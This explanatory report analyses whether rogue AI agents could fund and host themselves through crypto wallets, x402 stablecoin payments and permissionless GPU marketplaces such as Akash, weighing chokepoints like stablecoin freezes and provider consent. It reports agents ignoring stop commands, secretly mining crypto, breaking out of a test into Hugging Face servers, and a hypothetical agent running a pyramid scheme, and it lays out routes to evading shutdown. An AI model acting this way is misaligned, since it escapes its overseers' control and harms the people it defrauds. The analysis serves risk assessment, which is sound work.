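# Permissionless compute, cryptocurrency and decentralized inference as a base for rogue AI agents

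## The argument, its premises and its terms

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Most agents work for a person who starts them, pays for the computers they need and can switch them off. A rogue agent keeps acting without, or against, the wishes of anyone responsible for it. Cryptocurrency is digital money that anyone can hold and send without going through a bank. Many independent computers jointly maintain its ledger, called a blockchain. Permissionless computing services rent out processors, or run models on them, for any customer who pays and meets the technical conditions. Decentralized inference means running a trained model on machines that belong to many owners instead of one company. The question is whether these would let an agent that starts outside any AI laboratory, on a model anyone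 can download, get money and computing power without any person's approval.

In September 2026 a news aggregator credited the investor Haseeb Qureshi with the argument that rogue AIs need not hack a cloud, because crypto wallets and permissionless networks of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run) already exist. Qureshi had set out much of the thinking six months earlier in a podcast interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026). He argued there that crypto suits software better than people, since a program can check each step of a contract written in code and most people cannot. He also thought it "pretty inevitable" that AI agents living on their own money would exist in odd niches, much as plankton do. His firm invests in cryptocurrency projects, so he has a professional stake in machines adopting crypto, but he did not present this as good news and expected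 many of these agents to live by crime.

Other warnings involve theft. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next agents to go rogue will try to take over a "neocloud", a smaller company that rents out GPUs and often has weak security. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes an agent that moves to outside hardware and either pays for it or runs there without the knowledge of the people who do. Theft requires hacking skill and gives the victim a reason to look for the intruder. Buying compute requires only money, and the seller is willing, so better security at the seller would not prevent it, but checking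 who the customer is might.

### Five premises

Wallets and GPU networks do exist, but that alone does not show that rogue agents could live on them. The argument needs five premises:

1. An agent can hold and spend money.
2. It can buy computing power with that money.
3. It can earn at least what it spends.
4. Nobody can stop it cheaply.
5. It can spread enough to matter.

The claim about holding money has the firmest support, which comes from the design of wallets, stablecoins and machine payment systems. On a blockchain, whoever has the right cryptographic key controls the funds. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification among the features of crypto that directly affect AI. Payment companies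 are building another route, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) cites several services that let agents buy things over existing card networks or from bank accounts. Those services act for a consumer, though, so each purchase can be traced to a known customer. It is still an open question who can take the money away. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue widely used stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar), freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

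An agent can buy computing only from a seller that accepts its money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to model services and clouds that accept cryptocurrency. A company that accepts tokens may still ask for a passport, so whether an agent can buy computing depends on the checks that clouds, resellers and GPU marketplaces apply. It also depends on whether many people's machines can together run one large model at a useful speed, and on what a machine's owner can see and do when a stranger's agent runs on it.

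Whether an agent can earn enough to cover its running costs is more disputed, and Qureshi himself doubts most of the legal ways. In the Bankless interview, he argued that an agent that takes jobs is in effect reselling computing, and that the customer could buy the same model directly from its maker. An agent that trades has to beat financial firms, which would already be running thousands of copies of any model that could make a profit unaided. The remaining options are inventing a business, which he thought current models were terrible at, and crime, where an agent has the advantage that no court can jail it. His argument about jobs seems to overlook that customers often pay for a finished piece of work, not for the computing that went into it. Qu and colleagues add that an agent only needs to make a profit in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. But they concede that no fully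 self-sustaining agent existed as of April 2026, partly because of the economics. The most direct evidence on this premise is how agents' earnings compare with their running costs.

The claim that nobody can stop such an agent cheaply depends heavily on what "cheaply" means. Qureshi said that the FBI would have no idea which rack in which server farm held the agent. That may be true, but stopping an agent doesn't always require finding its machine. A stablecoin issuer, for example, can freeze a wallet without knowing where its holder runs. A chokepoint is any party or component that can halt an agent by refusing, freezing or disconnecting something it needs. The relevant evidence is how many chokepoints remain, who controls them and how fast those people act. Qu and colleagues hold that central control can make persistent agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread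 its operation across several providers and countries.

Opinions differ widely on how far rogue agents could spread. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* presents that forecast alongside the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, which a contact of the US homeland security secretary blamed on superintelligence. Investigators and the companies found ordinary technical faults, including a software bug and a router installation. Qu and colleagues make the more modest claim that even a small number of agents could matter, because early malware was also rare and still had lasting effects. Tests of whether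 models can copy themselves to new machines are relevant to the premise that agents can spread, as are comparisons of how fast they can be copied and removed.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, all five would be true only about one time in three. But the premises are not independent. An agent that earns more can rent more machines, and more machines make it harder to stop. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes this interaction from a builder's perspective, for an agent with its own cryptographic identity on a public blockchain. With its own income, the agent would no longer need its funder. Keeping its keys in sealed hardware, or splitting them among several parties, would remove the operator's control. A method of deriving new keys from the parent's would let the agent reproduce. Each extension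 looks limited on its own, but together they yield a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator can halt, although it would still depend on the blockchain. The paper therefore makes a mechanism for people to vote to pause the agent a condition for adding income and reproduction.

Part of the argument can hold even if a premise fails. An agent that earns nothing can operate until its funds run out, and a sponsor can provide more. It would be a smaller problem than a self-supporting agent, but it could still do harm while it had money.

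### What an agent consists of

Physically, an agent is a set of files and a program running on a computer. The weights are the trained model, billions of numbers stored in files that can take up a hundred gigabytes or more. One layer of software loads the weights onto GPUs and computes the model's output. A second layer, the agent framework, passes that output to tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back to the model. The agent also has a saved state, which contains instructions, notes and a history of past work, so that it can resume after a restart. Its keys are the passwords and access codes for online services and, if the agent has a wallet, the secret number that authorises payments.

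OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people have run on their own computers since November 2025, shows how exposed an agent's keys and stored conversations can be. In Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a badly configured OpenClaw installation lets outsiders read months of conversations and its whole configuration file, including every credential and signing key the agent uses. This is a serious weakness for an agent with its own money, because anyone who copies a wallet's key can spend what is in it. Builders hope to prevent this exposure with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep a program's data from the machine's owner.

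The weights don't have to be on the same machine as the rest of the agent. An OpenClaw agent can send its questions over the internet to a model that a company runs, so the agent itself is only a small set of text files plus a freely available framework. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that such an agent can copy itself by copying a few text files, but relies more on outside resources. The model company is one of those resources, and it can close the agent's account. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on the company, but it has to find and pay for GPUs powerful enough to run them.

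Open weights are model weights that a developer has published for anyone to download and run. They remove what used to look like the hardest step for a rogue agent. In older scenarios, a model has to smuggle its own weights out of the laboratory that made it. A security expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* considers detection almost certain because of the "noise" a 100-gigabyte transfer would make. Open weights are already on public servers, so an agent can use them without getting past a laboratory's security, and it has to bring only its state and its keys when it moves to a new machine. Open models still trail the best closed ones, so an agent running on open weights is likely to be less capable than one running on a laboratory's best model. Some observers expect the gap to show most in long tasks, the kind an agent must manage to support itself.

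### Permissionless, anonymous, decentralized, unstoppable

Writers on this subject often use "permissionless", "anonymous", "decentralized" and "unstoppable" interchangeably, though the words describe different things. A service is permissionless if anyone who pays and meets the technical conditions can use it without an operator's approval. A user is anonymous if nobody can connect the account to a person. A system is decentralized if no single party runs it. A program is unstoppable if nobody can halt it, although in practice people use the word when halting it would take more effort or agreement than anyone is likely to muster.

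An anonymous account at a centralized company has only some of these properties. Qureshi's example was a VPN provider (a seller of private internet connections) that does not check its customers' identities. Its customers are anonymous, but one company runs the servers and can close an account at once.

The opposite case is an identified user of a decentralized network. Suppose a woman buys tokens at an exchange that has checked her passport and spends them on a network of independently owned machines. No company runs the network, but investigators can trace the payments on the public ledger back to the exchange and ask for her name. Some networks are also less decentralized than they are described to be. Allen and colleagues repeat a common complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and in such projects someone can still bar a customer.

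A smart contract, a program stored and executed on a blockchain, comes closest to being unstoppable. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, which people could halt in 2016 only through a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. A contract survives because thousands of computers each repeat its small calculations, but a large language model needs far too much computation to run that way. An agent can therefore keep its money in a contract that is very hard to halt, while its model runs on ordinary machines whose owners can shut it down.

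A botnet is hard to stop because the infected computers belong to thousands of people who do not know about the infection, which makes clearing it slow. Its operator breaks into the computers with malware, so it needs no permissionless service. It may also be centralized, with one criminal commanding the whole network from one place. An agent that paid honestly for its servers would lack the botnet's protection, because the company renting them out would know which machines it had rented out, even if it did not know who the customer was.

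### Self-sovereign and unstoppable agents

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it persists by acquiring and allocating its own resources and can plan, decide and act online without continuing human participation. They break the definition into four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent carries out tasks, runs programs and deals with services without real-time human oversight.
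- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can migrate, copy itself or start again on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down alone.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

The argument does not require an agent to be conscious or to choose its own goal. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective a developer has given them, such as steady revenue, and that do not rewrite it. They divide the progression to self-sovereignty into four levels.

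| Level | What the agent can do | What still halts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Browse, run code and call services, using accounts, computers and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds, buy services and cover its costs from its income | Shutting down the host or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
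| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory and resume there | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own tools, code and tactics in response to countermeasures | Nothing within the reach of a single administrator |

An agent at the lowest level can already disobey. Krebs on Security describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her email in bulk and ignore her messages telling it to stop. The agent was out of her control for some minutes, but it ran on one machine in her possession, so she could run to the computer and stop it.

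Real agents are unlikely to fit the ladder neatly. An agent with a generous sponsor could copy itself across many machines without ever covering its costs, and so reach much of level three without level two. The four properties are therefore more useful as separate measurements than as steps in a fixed order.

In the IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues use a stronger term, unstoppable autonomous agents, for autonomous agents "that cannot be shut down", whether somebody deployed them to persist or they escaped a test environment and replicated. Such agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and access to other online services. For a self-sovereign agent, Qu and colleagues require only that no single actor can easily shut it down, so a cloud company, a token issuer and a court could still do it together. Read literally, the IC3 survey's definition rules out even a joint shutdown, and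 The DAO would not have met it. Evidence that an agent is self-sovereign therefore doesn't show that it is unstoppable.

Hu and Fangting also distinguish sovereign agents from self-sovereign ones. They call an agent sovereign when its infrastructure prevents even the person who deployed it from extracting its keys or signing in its place. Such an agent may still have an owner who set its objective and collects its profits. It becomes self-sovereign only when it has no owner and acts as its own principal.

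### Three origins

Some agents run alone because their makers want them to. *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, mentions people, some of them well funded, who told its author that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. Profit is a more ordinary motive. Qu and colleagues reason that an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform loses less when a platform suspends its account, and so earns its developer more over time. Early and partial attempts include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, and Conway, an experiment that gives agents crypto tools and leaves them to earn the money for their own computing. Such an agent is not rogue while its maker supervises it and takes responsibility for it, and *On the Loose* predicts that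 some self-sovereign agents will be lawful and even useful. Of the ways an agent can come to run alone, open weights help deliberate release the most, because the maker can choose the model, supply the initial funds and rent the first machine, and the agent has nothing to escape from.

Other agents may lose their owners. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild. The owner may die, lose the keys, or belong to an online organisation whose members drift away. The blockchain doesn't record the change, so the wallet keeps paying and the agent keeps working. When the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it years later by sending it funds. Their work is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, and does not document a real case. Most agents today would not last that long. An agent on an ordinary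 rented server stops when its dead owner's card no longer pays the bill, unless it has its own income and a host that accepts it.

An agent may also drift from its task while its owner is still there. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during its training. Qu and colleagues expect a slower drift in agents that must earn money, because an agent that adjusts to its results may move towards spam or fraud if either pays better than honest work, even though nobody designed it to. *Root Cause* supposes that an agent might also copy its workload for an innocent reason, to protect against hardware and software failures as a careful engineer would.

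The best-known case of drift came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them to do and that the test environment was extremely lax. Where the agents ran matters more here than the dispute over whether to call them "rogue". Hyperdimensional points out that they did not copy their weights or try to procure other computers, and that their model stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, where somebody could have shut it down. If an agent with open weights and its own wallet drifted on a rented machine, its owner would have fewer ways to stop it.

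## Paying without a bank account: wallets, stablecoins and machine payments

### How a program holds money

A program can open a crypto wallet without anyone's help. The wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys, which the program can generate on its own machine in a fraction of a second. On Ethereum and the networks built on top of it, the program picks a random number of up to 78 digits as the private key, then multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by that number to get the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from the public key. Finally, the program puts the public key through a hash function, which condenses data into a short code, and keeps 40 characters of the result as its address.

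Anyone can get a wallet address without a company issuing it. All they need is a key pair, as Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. The paper adds that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could replicate itself.

The blockchain, not the wallet, records how much money the wallet's owner has. When somebody sends tokens to the wallet's address, the computers that maintain the blockchain raise the balance recorded there, and the recipient doesn't have to approve the transfer or be online. To spend the tokens, the program writes a message with the recipient and the amount, and signs it with its private key. The network's computers check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, then update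 the ledger. This check cannot distinguish a person's signature from a program's. The network also charges a fee, called gas, usually in the blockchain's own currency, so an agent that holds only dollar tokens may be unable to send them.

Banks must identify their customers. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that an agent cannot meet this requirement because it has no legal status and cannot obtain government identification. A company registered for the agent would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. A blockchain doesn't give the agent legal status either. The agent can move the tokens, but a court might decide that they belong to its maker. A seller who has already been paid has little reason to care about this, so an agent can hold and spend money without legally owning it.

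Many agents today don't control their own keys. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that keep wallets for their users' agents and top them up from one central fund. These platforms can refuse to sign a payment. Other wallets require their owner to approve each payment, which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes as a remaining obstacle to automatic payment. The wallet's maker, not the blockchain, imposes both restrictions. A self-custodial wallet, in which the agent has the only copy of the key, has no approval step unless somebody builds one in.

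### One payment, step by step

The most widely used system for payments by software is x402, which x402's developers launched in May 2025. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's technical standards have long included and almost nobody used. ForkLog's *The agent economy* gives the example of CoinGecko, a company that sells cryptocurrency price data to agents for one cent per request. A purchase of this kind goes as follows:

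1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. According to Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference*, each entry on the list fully describes one payment option, and the buyer's software chooses one.
3. The agent signs an authorization for a single transfer. It specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, a time limit and a unique number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorization attached.
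4. The server checks the authorization, either by itself or through an intermediary called a facilitator. If the authorization is invalid, the server replies with code 402 again.
5. The server prepares the data, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas.
6. The server sends the data with a confirmation of the payment.

This sequence removes the difficulty with gas. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the payer signs the authorization off the blockchain and therefore pays no network fee, so an agent can buy things with only dollar tokens in its wallet. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* says that buyers also don't need accounts, subscriptions or API keys (the access codes that online services issue to customers). However, the agent risks paying for useless data, because its money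 moves before it sees the data and the blockchain offers no refund.

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency company, operated the first facilitator for live payments. Anyone can run a facilitator, but a few dominate. Ling and colleagues identified 30 on Base, a blockchain network associated with Coinbase, and the largest handled 64% of the payments there. Coinbase's facilitator gives each seller 1,000 free transactions a month and charges a tenth of a cent for each additional one.

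A facilitator never holds the buyer's money, and it cannot change the amount or the recipient without invalidating the signature. Its only control over a payment is whether to process it. Coinbase declines payments that involve addresses under US sanctions or addresses that its screening software rates as high-risk. The screening covers an address and its past transactions, so it can catch an agent whose money came from a known theft, but it does not establish who controls the address or whether that is a person. A seller that still wants the sale can settle a declined payment itself, because facilitators are optional. Cloudflare's documentation recommends using one mainly because it saves the seller from connecting to the blockchain directly.

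### Why agents use stablecoins

If an agent kept its money in bitcoin and the price fell by a fifth, funds for 30 days of computing would cover only 24. A seller charging one cent would have to keep updating its bitcoin price. A stablecoin lets both sides use dollar amounts. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the money moving through x402 was in USDC, the dollar stablecoin that Circle issues.

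Stability may not be the only reason for this choice. USDC has built-in support for the signed authorizations that x402 relies on, whereas Coinbase's facilitator has to use a separate mechanism for many other tokens. But USDC has a disadvantage for an agent trying to operate beyond anyone's control, because Circle can freeze it, whereas bitcoin has no issuer that could do so.

### How much of the traffic is real

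Supporters of agent payments often cite the number of transactions. Coinbase reports that its facilitator has handled more than 100 million on Base and the Solana blockchain, worth $28 million, or about 28 cents each. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites a count by the analysis company Chainalysis of about 138.5 million on Base alone by the end of September 2026. The average payment was smaller in the busiest week of the year, when 8.7 million payments came to about $367,950, or four cents each, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*.

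These totals are a poor measure of how much agents are buying, because faking x402 payments costs very little. The facilitator covers the gas, so someone can send the same money back and forth between their own wallets millions of times. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all the payments in their study cost about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment.

Their study covered 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it next, and treated wallets with the same unusual source of funds as linked. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% were between linked wallets. In one case, 337 linked wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single collecting wallet, which returned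 more than 98% of the money to the original funder. Ling and colleagues don't call the payments between linked wallets fraud, because a platform that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern.

Only the remaining 15% of payments reached someone outside any linked group. Of that money, $187,861 went to services that the researchers could find in Coinbase's public catalogue, and they treat this as the lower bound for genuine commerce. Their upper bound is $20.3 million, which is everything they could not show to be fictitious. The range is wide because a blockchain records who paid whom but not what the buyer received.

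Hodge instead estimated how much of the real commerce came from agents. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to identify agents. The lenient test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or use more than one seller. This reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000 over some sixteen months. Both tests probably miss some agents, because an agent that bought the same one-cent price feed every hour would look like an ordinary script.

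Some published figures are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment in August 2026 that had the same technical form as an x402 payment, but found that almost all of the money had passed through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Other uses of USDC's signed authorizations look identical to x402 on the ledger, so counts of this type can only set an upper limit. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, compares a reported $24 million over 30 days with $1.6 million after an analyst filtered out wallets that were trading with themselves.

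The weak demand is evidence against the claim that agents already have an economy to operate in, but it is not evidence that they cannot pay. A script that sends millions of fake payments goes through the same steps as an agent making a real purchase, and no person approves each payment in either case. The shortage of sellers is a more practical limitation. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 paid services advertised on Base, but the listings led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10. Just over half of the advertised servers still responded with a working request for payment. However, an agent can also send an ordinary token transfer to any business that accepts one.

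### Payments with a person behind them

Most of the rival systems from payment and technology companies are designed for agents that shop on someone's behalf. In Google's system, AP2, the user states what they want, the agent fills a cart within rules such as a price limit, and a payment mandate then authorises the charge. ForkLog reports that AP2 works only with verified merchants. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets users buy from shops within a conversation with an AI assistant. Visa extends its card network with credentials designed for agents, according to LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows*.

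These systems would be a poor fit for a rogue agent. An owner could cancel the card or the mandate if the agent drifted from its task, and an agent without an owner would have nobody to grant it a mandate. It could try to use a stolen card, but would then depend on the theft going unnoticed.

Xu also argues that cards cannot handle the tiny payments agents make, because processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents, far more than a model's answer to one short question may cost. That is true of single payments, but a seller can charge a card $20 for credit and deduct a fraction of a cent at a time. Stripe has adopted a similar idea in MPP, a system it developed with the blockchain company Tempo. ForkLog describes an agent that sets aside $100, draws on it for thousands of small purchases and settles them all in one transfer. Low fees are therefore not a decisive reason for an agent to prefer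 crypto. Crypto's more important advantage for a rogue agent is that nobody has to identify the agent.

### Four properties and three routes to harm

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency makes AI agents dangerous in ways that access to ordinary money does not. They trace the danger to four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government stands between the holder and the money, so none can easily halt a transfer.
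- Immutability: nobody can reverse a transaction or alter a smart contract once the network has accepted it.
- Pseudonymity: balances belong to addresses, not to named people.
- Trustless transactions: a smart contract pays out automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without relying on each other or on a court.

Marino and Juels illustrate the argument with an agent that is told to increase its crypto holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first route to harm, which they call Autonomy, comes from sovereignty and immutability. Nobody can remove the contract, so it keeps taking victims' money. The second, Anonymity, comes from pseudonymity, because investigators may be unable to connect the contract to the agent or to tell that an agent wrote it. The third, Automaticity, comes from trustless transactions. The agent can use its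 proceeds to hire helpers, who will work for it because the contract guarantees their pay. Marino and Juels mention that these helpers can include honest suppliers of computing power who don't know their customer is an AI agent, and a self-funding agent would rely on suppliers like these.

The paper argues from these properties and from imagined cases, and reports no experiments. Some of its claims are too strong. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", yet they later note that stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate funds. They also accept that authorities can exert control at exchanges, where people convert crypto to ordinary currency, and through companies that keep customers' keys. Sovereignty in their full sense therefore applies to an agent that holds its own keys to bitcoin or ether and finds sellers who accept those coins, but much less to one that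 relies on USDC.

Later measurements partly support the claim about anonymity. Ling and colleagues linked hundreds of wallets to a single funder using only public records, so spreading money across many addresses doesn't necessarily hide that they are connected. But Hodge could not tell from a transaction whether an agent or an ordinary script had made it, which supports Marino and Juels's narrower point that it may be hard to measure how much harm agents cause on blockchains. Hodge adds that agent payments tend to be too small and too numerous for controls designed around human spending, because those controls look for large sums and expect far fewer transactions.

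Irreversible payments can hurt the agent too. If it sends its savings to a wrong address or a fraudulent seller, it cannot get them back, and it has no bank to ask for help. A person in that position can earn more or borrow from a friend, but an agent without a sponsor might have no money left for its next hour of computing.

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before granting them access to wallets, limiting what they can spend and requiring a second party's signature on transfers. They also suggest that stablecoin issuers could demand evidence of human approval for unusual payments. Someone has to set up the spending limits and second signatures at the start. They would help an owner whose agent later drifts from its intended behavior, but a person who wanted to release an agent beyond anyone's control would leave them out. The issuer's check could still apply in that case, because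 it doesn't depend on the agent's maker.

### Automation or autonomy

The IC3 survey lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the common misconceptions about crypto and AI. Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is the ability to resist tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. A wallet provides neither, since it doesn't make the model more capable and whoever administers the server can still switch the agent off. It provides automation, which lets the agent trade and pay without a person approving each step and which ordinary financial systems can also offer.

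Juels worked on both the survey and the earlier paper, and their arguments conflict less than they seem to. Marino and Juels mainly address stopping what an agent does on the blockchain, while the survey's reply is about stopping the agent itself. In the pyramid scheme, an administrator who shut down the server would stop the agent from writing new contracts or spending the proceeds, but the existing contract would keep accepting deposits.

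The survey's reply is more reassuring when an agent runs on its owner's laptop than when it pays a hosting company in tokens. The owner can stop the agent. The company could too, but it has no obvious reason to while the bills are paid, and it may not know that its customer is a program.

An agent needs only automation to hold and spend money. Allen and colleagues grant that such automation is possible, and wallets already provide it. Marino and Juels give good reasons to think outsiders will struggle to prevent or reverse this spending, at least when no stablecoin issuer or exchange is involved. But they assume the agent is already running and has funds. Someone has to make the first deposit, and the agent has to find a seller of computing power that will accept its tokens without checking its identity.

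## Renting computers: identity-checked clouds, resellers and GPU marketplaces

Before accepting a customer, a large cloud provider may have an employee review the account, while on some marketplaces a program checks only the price and the deposit. An agent can split its purchases, renting a small machine for its files from one company and buying a model's output from another.

| Type of service | What it asks of a new customer | Who owns the hardware | Who can end the service |
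|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | A payment card, and sometimes an account review or a contract | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Specialist GPU cloud | A contract, for long rentals | Usually the GPU cloud | The GPU cloud |
| Small host or reseller | Varies; some accept cryptocurrency | The host, or a larger company that supplies the reseller | The host or reseller, and any company that supplies it |
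| DePIN marketplace | A wallet with enough money for a deposit | Many separate providers | The provider that runs the job |
| Seller of model output | Usually an account with credit; some accept cryptocurrency | The seller, or a company it rents from | The seller |

### Who has to agree

One ordinary way to rent GPUs is through a large internet company such as Akamai. According to its Korean price list, *클라우드 GPU 요금*, customers can add credit from PayPal but must keep a valid credit card on the account. They can sign up directly for the smallest GPUs, which start at $0.52 an hour, but have to apply for a larger GPU with 96 GB of memory, at $3 an hour. Akamai advises new customers to contact its AI team, who help with an account review, and it requires a contract for some GPU models.

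Requiring a card is a lighter check than requiring a passport, but it relies on the bank having already identified the cardholder. An agent with only a crypto wallet would fail this check. An agent working for someone with a cloud account might never face it, because its owner has already passed. If that agent drifted from its task, it could rent more machines in the owner's name until someone noticed the charges. A person who deliberately released an agent could also pay with their own card, but this would give investigators a name to start from.

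Neoclouds, which Sutskever expects rogue agents to attack, are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs for AI. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) attributes their lower prices partly to thin margins and to buildings designed for dense racks of GPUs. But the GPUs aren't always available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100, an Nvidia GPU widely used for large models, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. GPUs offered without such a commitment had sold out. When supply is this short, sellers can choose their customers, and they have little reason to choose an anonymous one who can pay for only a week.

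Small hosts and resellers set their own terms, and even those that accept cryptocurrency may ask for a customer's name. Using a reseller can also mean that more companies are able to stop an agent. If the reseller rents its machines from a large cloud, that cloud can shut down the agent's machine without knowing who the reseller's customer is.

The closest match to the permissionless GPU networks in Qureshi's argument is a DePIN (decentralized physical infrastructure network) marketplace, where hardware owners offer their machines and receive payment through a blockchain. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, say that these networks provide "permissionless compute", which anyone, including a smart contract, can buy without an account or the consent of any company or jurisdiction. Akash, one of the best-documented marketplaces, almost meets this description.

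### A lease on Akash

The company Overclock Labs built Akash and remains its main developer. Customers pay in ACT, a credit worth about one dollar. They can buy it with a card through Akash's website, or obtain it by giving up AKT, the network's own token. An agent with its savings in USDC would first have to exchange some for AKT. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a lease as follows:

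1. **Order.** The customer writes a file that specifies the programs to run, the hardware they need and the highest acceptable price. The customer submits a request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least 5 ACT or so, and pays a network fee in AKT. This opens an order for about five minutes.
2. **Bids.** Providers' software compares the order with their free hardware and bids automatically, usually within two minutes.
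3. **Lease.** The customer accepts a bid. The blockchain records the lease and its price, and the provider reserves the hardware.
4. **Deployment.** The customer sends the full instructions, called the manifest, directly to the provider. The provider downloads the programs and starts them, typically within a minute.
5. **Payment.** The provider earns a fixed amount for each block, the batch of transactions that the blockchain adds about every six seconds. The money comes from the deposit, which the blockchain holds in escrow.
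6. **Closure.** The lease ends when the customer or the provider closes it, or when the deposit runs out. The programs stop, and the customer gets back any unspent money.

According to Akash Network, the blockchain tracks what the provider has earned instead of transferring money at every block, and the provider can withdraw that amount at any time.

The minimum deposit doesn't last long on an expensive machine. If the winning bid is 8,500 millionths of an ACT per block, at 600 blocks an hour, the machine costs 5.10 ACT an hour and a 5 ACT deposit lasts 59 minutes. (Akash Network uses the same bid in an example, but a decimal error there makes the money seem to last ten times as long.) Akash sends no automatic warning when the deposit is low, and a customer who runs out must place a new order. An agent can't do that if its only machine has stopped.

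Akash keeps the order, bids, lease and accounts on its blockchain, but the computing happens on providers' physical machines. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* defines a provider as a data centre or infrastructure operator. The provider pays for the electricity and receives the manifest over an ordinary encrypted web connection, so it knows which programs it has agreed to run, even if it doesn't know who sent them. The manifest can also include the passwords needed to download private software.

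The lease process includes no identity check, and no employee has to approve the customer. But a company does have to consent, contrary to Hu and Long's description, because there is no lease unless a provider bids. The provider's software normally bids automatically. The provider can later withdraw its consent by closing the lease, which Akash Network describes as rare. The customer then keeps the rest of the deposit and can look for another provider.

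Overclock Labs' *Client Engineering* (2026) describes separating Akash's main website, where Akash manages the customer's wallet, from Console Air, an application for customers who use crypto directly. Someone who pays by card through the main website deals with a company much as any cloud customer does. Whether Akash is permissionless therefore depends partly on how the customer uses it.

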